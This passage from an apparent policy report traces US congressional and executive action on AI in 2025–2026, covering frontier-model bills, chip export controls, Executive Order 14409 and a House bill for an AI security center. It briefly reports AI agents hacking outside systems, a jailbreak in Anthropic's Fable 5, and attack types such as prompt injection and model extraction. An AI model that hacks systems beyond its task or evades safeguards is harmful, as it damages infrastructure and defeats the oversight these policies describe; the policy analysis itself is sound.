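The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, although the Energy Department would have run the program. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted fewer rules for AI companies. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that he had introduced his own bill, supported by the technology industry, to create a regulatory "sandbox" in which companies could seek temporary relief from federal rules.

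According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, Blumenthal was the only cosponsor until Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined on 19 March 2026. She chaired a Commerce subcommittee, and Chemical Facility Security News said this might be enough to get the bill considered. But Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the referral to committee as the only action, and Blackburn as the only one of the committee's 28 members to have signed on.

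In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked outside systems, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, which Solender (2026) quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they wrote that the incidents had removed "lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do to the country's "cyber infrastructure". Solender quoted no passages about civil liberties or jobs. The senators' bill fit these incidents well because it covered agents that act without instructions.

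House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Two weeks later, MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported that Hawley planned a different remedy, a bill to make companies liable for agents they had designed recklessly. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, but that companies should pay for the damage either way.

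S.2938 appears not to have moved past introduction, and it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its failure to advance is better evidence about the effect of framing than the failure of Romney's bill, which had only two weeks to pass. But it still doesn't isolate that effect, because S.2938 also put heavy duties on developers, wasn't attached to must-pass legislation, and went to a committee whose chairman was trying to reduce regulation.

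### The moratorium on state AI laws

Cruz and other Republicans were more worried about state AI laws. In 2025 the House included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws in H.R. 1, the Trump administration's tax and spending bill. Because H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, the Senate could pass it, including the moratorium, with a simple majority rather than the usual 60 votes.

The moratorium would have displaced state rules on far more than frontier models, without putting federal rules in their place. California House Democrats objected that this would undo work by states led by both parties, such as rules on disclosing training data and on using AI to communicate with patients.

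Late in the negotiations, Cruz and Blackburn offered a revised version. On 30 June, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) working on children's online safety, consumer protection and other issues wrote to Senate leaders to oppose it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project called it a giveaway to large technology companies that would leave children unprotected.

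Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium also voted to remove it once they had lost, so fewer than 99 senators opposed it. Even so, it had failed in a Republican Senate despite being attached to a must-pass bill and despite its supporters' arguments about competition with China.

### The defense act and the executive order

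Cruz told a hearing in September that "America is in an AI race with China", and Roll Call reported that he was still interested in a moratorium on state AI laws but had not decided which bill to attach it to. Supporters next tried to put preemption into the defense act for fiscal year 2026, the law that contained the NSA's guidance on model theft.

The negotiators left out the provision that would have taken power over AI regulation away from every state when they released their text on 7 December. According to MeriTalk, Trump and key Republicans in Congress supported the provision, but members of both parties strongly resisted it. The negotiators did accept optional advice for AI companies.

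Trump turned to an executive order instead. He wrote that there must be "only One Rulebook" if the country was to keep its lead in AI, and signed the order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

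An executive order can't repeal a state law, so these laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or a state gave way. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework that would override them, so preemption would come up again in 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on a reworked House draft that would override only state laws less strict than its own rules.

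### Do rules at home help China?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against regulation before a House subcommittee. He said American developers were caught between overzealous European rules and excessive state and local ones, which undercut the effort to stay ahead of China. Reason applied the same argument to Hawley's bill, saying that time and money spent on compliance can't go into better products. Trump has also warned that burdensome regulation could make the country lose the technology race, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

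The argument must assume that American rules cause a substantial delay and that Chinese developers face nothing similar. The second assumption is only partly true. Since 2023, China has required many companies to carry out a security assessment and register with the government before offering a chatbot to the public, although these rules mostly concern political content.

How much delay an American rule causes depends on the rule. Fifty different state laws could be expensive to follow, which is a reason to have one national law, but that law could be strict. S.2938 had no preemption clause, so it would have added a federal duty on top of the state ones. But it set no waiting period and no pass mark, so a well-run program might have delayed developers very little. Thierer's objection applies much more strongly to a license that takes months.

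American companies would have faced one clear disadvantage abroad. S.2938 covered systems deployed in "interstate or foreign commerce", so an American developer would have had to join the program before selling a model in Indonesia, while a Chinese competitor selling there would not. The Chinese company would have had the same duties once it sold to Americans.

The counterargument is that insecure American models help China more than regulation does. A lead in AI is worth much less if a rival can copy the best model for a fraction of what it cost to build, and a model that attackers can manipulate is a weakness in any system that depends on it. Romney's group accepted this argument for binding cybersecurity standards. Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar also worried about theft but proposed only a government study, so lawmakers can share this concern without supporting regulation.

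Other politicians denied that the country had to choose between safety and competitiveness. In August 2026, several senators wrote to the administration that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on American models could make Chinese models look cheaper and more predictable, and asked for a clear public framework instead (Senator Warner's office, 2026). A month later, Senate majority leader John Thune said that Congress could put guardrails around the more serious threats without harming America's position in the AI race (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

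The point about theft is the strongest of these replies, but it supports Romney's bill more than it supports S.2938. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have required developers to show their model weights to the government, but not to protect those weights from anyone else.

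## 2025–2026: bills on AI chips and Chinese models

The security case for bills that keep American chips and money out of China is as strong as for any bill on AI, and these bills put no duties on the companies that develop frontier models. Critics of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill said that testing American models would help China. That objection is harder to make against these bills, although Nvidia's allies have made it. Some of the bills would cost Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, a lot of business. Nvidia fought one of them in 2025 and, with the White House's help, got it dropped.

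### Chinese models and American money

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 contains two bans on DeepSeek. One of them, Section 1532, applies to the Defense Department and, as Kraus notes, covers every DeepSeek model and models from companies linked to DeepSeek's funder. The secretary of defense must also consider guidance against using AI from other companies that are based in an adversary nation or support the Chinese military.

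Section 6604 is narrower. It effectively bans DeepSeek's app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. It is less clear that the section would stop an agency from running DeepSeek's published model weights on its own computers, without the app.

Neither ban applies to private companies or the public. American developers lose nothing and might gain a few customers. Hardly anyone with influence in Washington had a reason to object, so the bans are weak evidence of how much a security argument can help a bill pass.

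The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), also part of the defense act, bars Americans from knowingly making certain investments in sensitive foreign technology and requires them to report others to the Treasury Department. It puts into law and expands a Treasury program that grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. The program already covered semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China. According to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), Congress added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and extended the rules to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Maduro.

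The Treasury has until 13 March 2027, or 450 days, to write the new rules. Congress authorized $150 million a year for the program for two years, according to Mondaq's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime*. Kraus calculates that this is about nine times the annual amount the department requested in early 2024.

The existing rules prohibit Americans from investing in a Chinese AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Romney and Hawley bills, and require notice of investments in systems above 10^23. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so investing in it can require notice. Congress has put no such duty, based on training compute, on American companies that train larger models.

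The COINS Act shows that Congress will restrict some American businesses on security grounds, but much of the burden was not new because investors had already been subject to the Treasury's rules for almost a year.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act, from Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Elizabeth Warren (D-Massachusetts), was meant to give American customers access to advanced AI chips before Chinese customers. It would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before exporting and barred them from offering foreign buyers better prices, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*.

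The priority rule would have worked much like a ban on sales to China if American companies always had orders waiting. If chips were plentiful, Nvidia could have filled its American orders and then sold the rest to China.

In October 2025, the Senate passed its version of the defense act, which included the GAIN AI Act, by 77 to 20. Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final text, which the Senate passed in December, also by 77 to 20. Since the tally was the same with and without the GAIN AI Act, neither vote is evidence of how many senators cared about it.

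Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the campaign to remove the bill and the White House backed the campaign. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against him. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and Trump said the government would take 25% of the proceeds. The rule that followed included limits tied to sales to American customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Those limits resemble the principle behind the GAIN AI Act, so the administration seems to have objected less to the principle than to putting it in a law it couldn't change later.

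### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) that same month. The version his committee approved would work as follows:

1. An exporter needs a license from the Commerce Department to send chips above a certain power to a "country of concern", such as China or Russia.
2. The department notifies Congress before it approves the license, much as the government does before large arms sales.
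3. Congress can stop the license by passing a joint resolution.
4. Chips above a second, higher threshold cannot go to those countries at all for two years. These include Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.

The third step gives Congress limited power, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature, and a president whose Commerce Department wants to approve a sale would probably veto it. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions that Congress had passed against arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and others, and the Senate failed to override him. The review would mostly give members advance warning and a chance to object in public, while the two-year ban would need no further vote.

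The committee approved the bill 42–2 on 21 January 2026, with one member voting present. Mast said that Huang could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for video games, but that these chips were about "the future of military warfare", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks of New York, had introduced his own bill to ban H200 sales outright, but he and other Democrats supported Mast's bill once it included the two-year ban.

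David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that the bill would limit the president's control over chip exports. The activist Laura Loomer warned that if Democrats won the House, their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, could use the bill to approve sales to China. She was mistaken, because a resolution could block a license but not grant one. Democrats won the House that November, and Jeffries came out in favor of tighter limits.

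Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, thought that Congress would make a poor regulator and that a review at the end of the licensing process could delay production. He suggested moving the review to the beginning.

The bill advanced out of committee almost unanimously but doesn't appear to have had its own vote on the House floor. Majority Leader Steve Scalise had not taken a position on it, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

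### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) in May 2025 to make it easier to detect chip smuggling, which undermines export limits. His cosponsors included Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar, who introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act a month later. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* (2026) traces the bill to a congressional report on DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips.

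The Commerce Department would require makers of advanced chips to include a way of verifying where exported chips are, and the companies would have to report diversion. One method researchers have proposed is to time a chip's reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of Singapore and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because the network might be busy.

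The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. *UNANIMOUS*, from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42 to 0. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

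This bill comes closer than the others to regulating an American company's product. But it does not impose a binding duty in the sense used for frontier models, because it applies to chipmakers' exports.

### The MATCH and BLADE Acts

China can also make its own chips, but it needs foreign equipment to do so. Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) on 2 April 2026, with a companion bill in the Senate (S. 4281). The act was meant to ban sales to China of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and to name five Chinese chip companies as restricted buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

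Dutch and Japanese companies make much of this equipment. Their governments would get 150 days to match American restrictions, as FDD Action (2026) explains. If they refused, the Commerce Department would extend its own controls to foreign machines built with American technology. Allied governments might resent this, but American toolmakers could gain if their foreign competitors had to follow the same rules.

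The BLADE Act (S. 5252) has been less prominent. Senate leaders left it out of their July 2026 package. Lau and colleagues list it among the bills whose language lawmakers circulated that November for the next defense act, but Eastland's account of the December deal names only the other three.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several related bills in 2026. Its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records the votes on 22 April.

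| Bill | Date | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 21 January | 42–2 |
| Annual report on China's AI capabilities | 21 January | 47–0 |
| Chip Security Act | 26 March | 42–0 |
| MATCH Act | 22 April | 36–8 |
| H.R. 8283, against foreign extraction of American models' key features | 22 April | 43–0 |
| H.R. 6996, to promote American AI exports | 22 April | 37–7 |

The cost to American companies does not explain these votes well. The Chip Security Act would create new work for chipmakers and had no recorded opponents, while a bill to help American companies export had seven. Members of this committee regularly deal with foreign adversaries, so the bills may have been less popular in the whole House than these votes suggest.

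### The argument that controls help China

A former congressman argued against the three main chip bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he had voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He expects chip controls to have the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

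The satellite case is a fair warning about controls that other countries don't share. It is a weaker objection to the MATCH Act, which is meant to align allies' controls with American ones and to deny China the machines it needs to make replacements for American chips. Huawei's growth may be a response to American restrictions, but China was promoting its own chip industry long before them, and demand for AI chips has grown almost everywhere.

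The Semiconductor Industry Association objected to chip tracking in particular, calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That became harder to defend on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia, a member of the association, said it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are. This shows that tracking can work with customers who cooperate, but a smuggler would try to disable it.

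### From the Senate package to the Nvidia affair

In July 2026, Senate leaders added the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to a package of amendments to the defense act for fiscal year 2027. They shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Banks and Warren had again worked together to get chip limits included. Technology companies opposed all three bills, and the White House had not stated a position on the package.

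The package was stuck, however, because Democrats had blocked debate on the whole defense bill because they objected to the war with Iran and the bill's cost. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version.

Two weeks later, on 29 October, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was an asset of Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centers. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and already faced allegations of helping China get restricted chips. China denies the espionage claim. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with her but has said he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information.

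He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed it to. In between, Mast released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that 225,000 of these were for Tencent and Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies. By May the two chipmakers had delivered none of the approved chips, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China.

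Banks and Warren, sponsors of the chip bills, immediately cited the affair in a joint call for Congress to pass the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Jeffries promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final defense act, and Speaker Mike Johnson also supported chip restrictions.

The White House also changed its approach. A year earlier, it had backed Nvidia's campaign to remove the GAIN AI Act. This time it added provisions to the AI OVERWATCH Act to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centers abroad, and officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act. The administration still did not endorse either bill.

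### The deal of December 2026

Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, was the last person to agree. He chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. On 3 December he approved adding the three bills to the defense act, shortly before opening a hearing with Huang. Scott said at the hearing that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

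Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any. He blamed a long supply chain, in which the culprit might be "our customers' customers' customer", The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reported. His explanation is probably true of some cases, and it is also a good argument for the Chip Security Act, since a company that can't follow its chips through several resellers needs another way to find them.

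House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills, according to Eastland, who relied on people familiar with the negotiations. The people told her that the bills had changed little. The main provisions were to be:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act:** a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern, and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.
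- **Chip Security Act:** a tracking requirement for exported chips, which companies could meet by verifying location or monitoring inventory.
- **MATCH Act:** the new controls on chipmaking equipment, but with a license requirement in place of a ban on servicing restricted machines that Chinese companies already own.

Lau and colleagues had described the revised AI OVERWATCH Act two days earlier as a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, so the length of the ban was still uncertain.

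The three bills had not become law by 4 December 2026. Both chambers still had to pass the defense act, and then either Trump had to sign it or Congress had to override his veto, as it did with an earlier defense act in January 2021. The furthest stage the bills had clearly reached was "reported".

### Why these bills survived and the GAIN AI Act did not

The AI OVERWATCH and GAIN AI Acts had the same two lead sponsors in the Senate, sought passage through the same annual bill, and faced the same opponent. Supporters of both argued that American chips should not strengthen China, although the GAIN AI Act's supporters talked more about American companies waiting for chips and Mast, arguing for the AI OVERWATCH Act, talked more about war. The slightly more military argument might have helped, but it can't explain much, because the AI OVERWATCH Act's supporters had been making it since December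 2025 without getting a floor vote.

In 2025 the Senate passed a bill containing the GAIN AI Act, but Nvidia defeated the provision in the final negotiations, where nobody has to vote in public. In January 2026, 42 members of a House committee voted for Mast's bill even though Sacks opposed it. Security arguments seem to make members reluctant to vote no, but that does little to protect a provision that can be removed without a vote.

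Nvidia was in a much worse position to lobby when the 2026 bills reached this private stage. The elections may have helped the bills as well as the affair. Democrats had won both chambers in the same weeks, and Jeffries was due to become speaker in January, so Republicans who opposed the bills could expect to face them again in a less friendly House. The affair also gave people new reasons to believe the security argument, and that effect can't be separated from the damage to Nvidia's influence.

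The bills had also become easier to accept. Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips, so an 18-month ban would stop him from allowing sales he said he opposed. Even Huang had changed his position. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, which was the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. When Banks pointed this out, Huang said he didn't know the bill's details.

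Rules for American AI developers remained less urgent than limits on chip exports. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), written two weeks before the hearing, the law firm Crowell & Moring thought Congress might restrict chip exports before the end of the year. It listed safety rules for frontier models among the priorities of the Congress that would begin in January.

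## 2026: executive review of models and the security provisions in committee

By June 2026, Congress had debated frontier models for almost three years without giving any agency a say in when a company could release one. The Trump administration then acted on its own, and on 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. About two weeks later, officials used export controls to make the AI developer Anthropic withdraw two models already on the market. Meanwhile, congressional committees worked on much milder measures, most of them capacity provisions.

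### An invitation to developers

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), treats frontier models mainly as a cybersecurity problem. It has the NSA's director decide which models are "covered frontier models". The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop classified benchmarks to test a model's cyber abilities, and set the level at which a model is covered. The order has no compute threshold. Because outsiders can't see the tests, a developer may not know whether its model qualifies, but it can ask the government to check during development.

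A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. These partners are supposed to use the model to strengthen critical infrastructure's defenses before attackers can use it too. A Treasury-led clearinghouse would check the software flaws people found and help distribute the fixes. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public might wait much longer than 30 days for it.

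Industry representatives had argued that a longer review would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to join, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Sensitive details about many models would also be held in federal systems, where attackers might look for them. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse.

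### Compared with the mandatory review of 2024

Romney's bill, S.5616, would have made developers submit test results to a new Commerce Department office that could prohibit a release. The two schemes differ on almost every point:

| | Executive Order 14409 | S.5616 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Required |
| Models | Those with strong cyber abilities, as judged by the NSA's director | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations that met the bill's other conditions |
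| Risks | Cyber | Cyber and CBRN |
| Who tests | The government, given access to the model | The developer |
| Time | Up to 30 days | 90 days for the first review |
| Power to stop a release | None | Yes, with an appeal |
| Penalties | None | Fines, and prison for defying a prohibition |
| How to end it | A president can revoke it | Congress must pass another law |

The order could give the government better evidence in one respect, because agencies with access to a model can test it themselves. Romney's office would have relied heavily on developers' reports. The order's benchmarks also measure what a model can do, rather than how much it helps a person, which was the measure in S.5616. A model that is good at breaking into computers would therefore probably be covered even if nobody had told it to break into one.

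But being covered has few consequences. A developer breaks no rule by ignoring the scheme, or by releasing a model after officials tell it they have found something alarming. The order also leaves out biological weapons, which had worried senators since the hearings of 2023, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

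The order denies licensing power only in its section on frontier models. It doesn't limit what officials can do under other laws, and they soon relied on a different power.

*June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) traces the dispute to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify cutting off access so broadly. The administration then put both models under export controls.

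American export rules generally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users and its own foreign employees in real time, so it removed public access to both models worldwide, including in the United States. Even Romney's bill would have required a review first and allowed an appeal.

Four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for the legal basis of the controls and a date when access would return. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports on national security grounds. It is less clear whether the act covers customers who query a model on an American company's computers without receiving a copy of it. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the department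 had treated remote use of a provider's computers as a service, not an export of software. Officials could argue that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, are themselves technology that crosses the border.

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government over the harm to its business. White House officials at first wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. It withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, before a court had much time to consider whether they were lawful. Anthropic had by then blocked the original jailbreak. Lutnick warned that the department could reconsider if the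 company broke its commitments.

The administration didn't always need a legal order to restrict access to a model. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted organizations at the White House's request.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Dean Ball, who had criticized the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and was about to join OpenAI, said that the rules for getting approval kept changing and that even the administration didn't know what they were. Both were objecting to an arbitrary process, and someone who thinks Fable 5 was dangerous could agree with them. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear process based on technical facts.

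### Draft standards and a departing director

The White House announced the voluntary scheme's clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that officials had sent draft standards to the leading developers by 27 July, but no draft was public by the end of the month. Officials were also considering going well beyond a voluntary scheme by creating an independent regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight.

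CAISI, the government's main office for testing models, had no permanent head after its director, Chris Fall, left in July. He had held the job for three months and had joined the June talks with Anthropic. CAISI also still had no statute of its own, so a Commerce Secretary could rename it again or close it. A House bill introduced during the Anthropic dispute was meant to establish CAISI in law.

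### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June with three other Republicans and one Democrat. Four days later, a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (House Science Committee, 2026), was ready for the committee, which amended it further at the markup. The replacement would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

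The new name keeps the initials CAISI but replaces "Standards" with "Security". The last line of the text still uses the old name by mistake. The word "safety" does not appear in the text. Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would have the center work on the "security, and safety" of AI systems, according to the text at Bill Sponsor.

The center's main duties under H.R. 9363 would be to:

- evaluate and improve protections against attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection, jailbreaks, tampering and the extraction of models;
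- test systems by voluntary agreement with developers for risks to national or economic security, including CBRN and cyber risks;
- assess systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and compare their abilities;
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and find out whether companies follow them.

The director would have 180 days to define which systems are covered, based on their characteristics and abilities. CBRN and cyber are only examples of the risks the center could test for, so it could also test for loss of control if that threatened national security. Romney's office could not have required such a test. The center's scope can be broader because companies can refuse its tests. Chinese developers couldn't sign these agreements, but the center could download and test any model whose weights they had published.

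Developers that cooperated would be well protected. The center could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. For example, if a developer shared internal tests showing that its model helped beginners make a nerve agent, California couldn't use those tests to enforce its own law on frontier models. The center could publish its own evaluations, but the text doesn't settle what happens when an evaluation relies on information the company supplied.

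This rule may be necessary, because companies will share less information if they expect to be punished for it. It also means the government could know about a danger but be unable to act on the best evidence of it. The bill separately denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, and the center would close after five years unless Congress renewed it. A draft from earlier in June, the Great American AI Act, would have authorized five times as much each year, according to FedScoop. The center could hire only 15 people outside the normal rules on appointments and pay, a small number for an office that is supposed to keep up with several of the world's richest companies. The limit in S.5616 is 50.

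H.R. 9363 is a security bill by its title and scope, but its provisions are much the same as those of the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024, which would have put the same office into law to promote innovation and leadership. Both bills cleared committee easily. Even with a security rationale, H.R. 9363 had not yet advanced further than the 2024 bill.

### Ten bills on 25 June

According to Mondaq, the committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June, along with nine other AI bills. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) puts the total at eleven and dates their approval to July.

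The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists ten bills. The figure of eleven probably comes from the Great American AI Act, which was split into eleven bills for different committees. At least one of those went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Three of the Science Committee's ten, on research computing and AI education, have much lower numbers than the June bills, so they were not new pieces of the draft. The two sets overlap only in part.

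Only two of the ten bills are mainly about security. The other is H.R. 9333, which would have NIST set up a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes common definitions and a national database, through which companies could learn of weaknesses that others discover. The database would depend on companies reporting their own flaws.

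The remaining eight cover matters such as teacher training, research computing, the labeling of AI-generated content and data centers' use of energy and water. A bill to document AI models could help security testers, but it is aimed at users and developers in general. Counting all ten as security bills would greatly overstate the committee's concern about frontier models.

None of them had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them with other parts of the package for a vote in December.

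### The intelligence bills for fiscal 2027

The intelligence committees had an easier route, because Congress usually includes their annual act in the defense act. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 20 May, two weeks before Trump's order. The bill has a separate title on AI with eleven sections.

Most of these provisions concern the intelligence agencies' own use of AI. Two cover targeting, including one on labeling AI outputs, and another covers research into whether AI might cause a conflict to escalate by accident. Section 711 would ban certain models from the agencies' systems. Section 710 deals with the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. That choice comes up more often as AI models get better at finding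 flaws.

Section 704 covers the NSA's AI Security Center. It has the same title as section 607 of the committee's previous bill, which suggests that the committee wanted to try again for the research test bed that Congress had mostly dropped in 2025.

The House Intelligence Committee also approved a bill that would codify and expand the center, ExecutiveGov reported. Congress had already codified the center in 2024, so the expansion matters more than the codification. The House bill would also increase funding for intelligence agencies to use frontier models, create a chief AI officer for those agencies, and improve the sharing of information about AI threats across the government.

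Both committees are interested in the NSA's center, so some provision on it has a good chance of surviving. Three days after the order, Trump also directed the NSA in a memorandum to work with industry, through the center, on protecting data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing and technical support. That work overlaps with the guidance on AI theft that Congress had ordered from the NSA the previous December without setting a deadline.

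### AI incidents at the Defense Department

The House's defense bill would set up a program to record and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department. MeriTalk reports that it would cover development, testing, purchasing and everyday use, and Lau and colleagues add that it would protect whistleblowers.

The program resembles H.R. 9333 but has two advantages. The department can order its own staff to report problems, while NIST would have to rely on voluntary reports, and the program is part of a bill that Congress almost always passes. Its reach is smaller, however, because the department might never learn that a model had misbehaved in its developer's laboratory if the military was not involved.

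The same bill would have the Pentagon keep human commanders responsible when AI is used in attacks, track China's AI abilities, and assess the risk of spying on military AI data centers. None of these provisions regulates what private developers may release.

### The defense act in December

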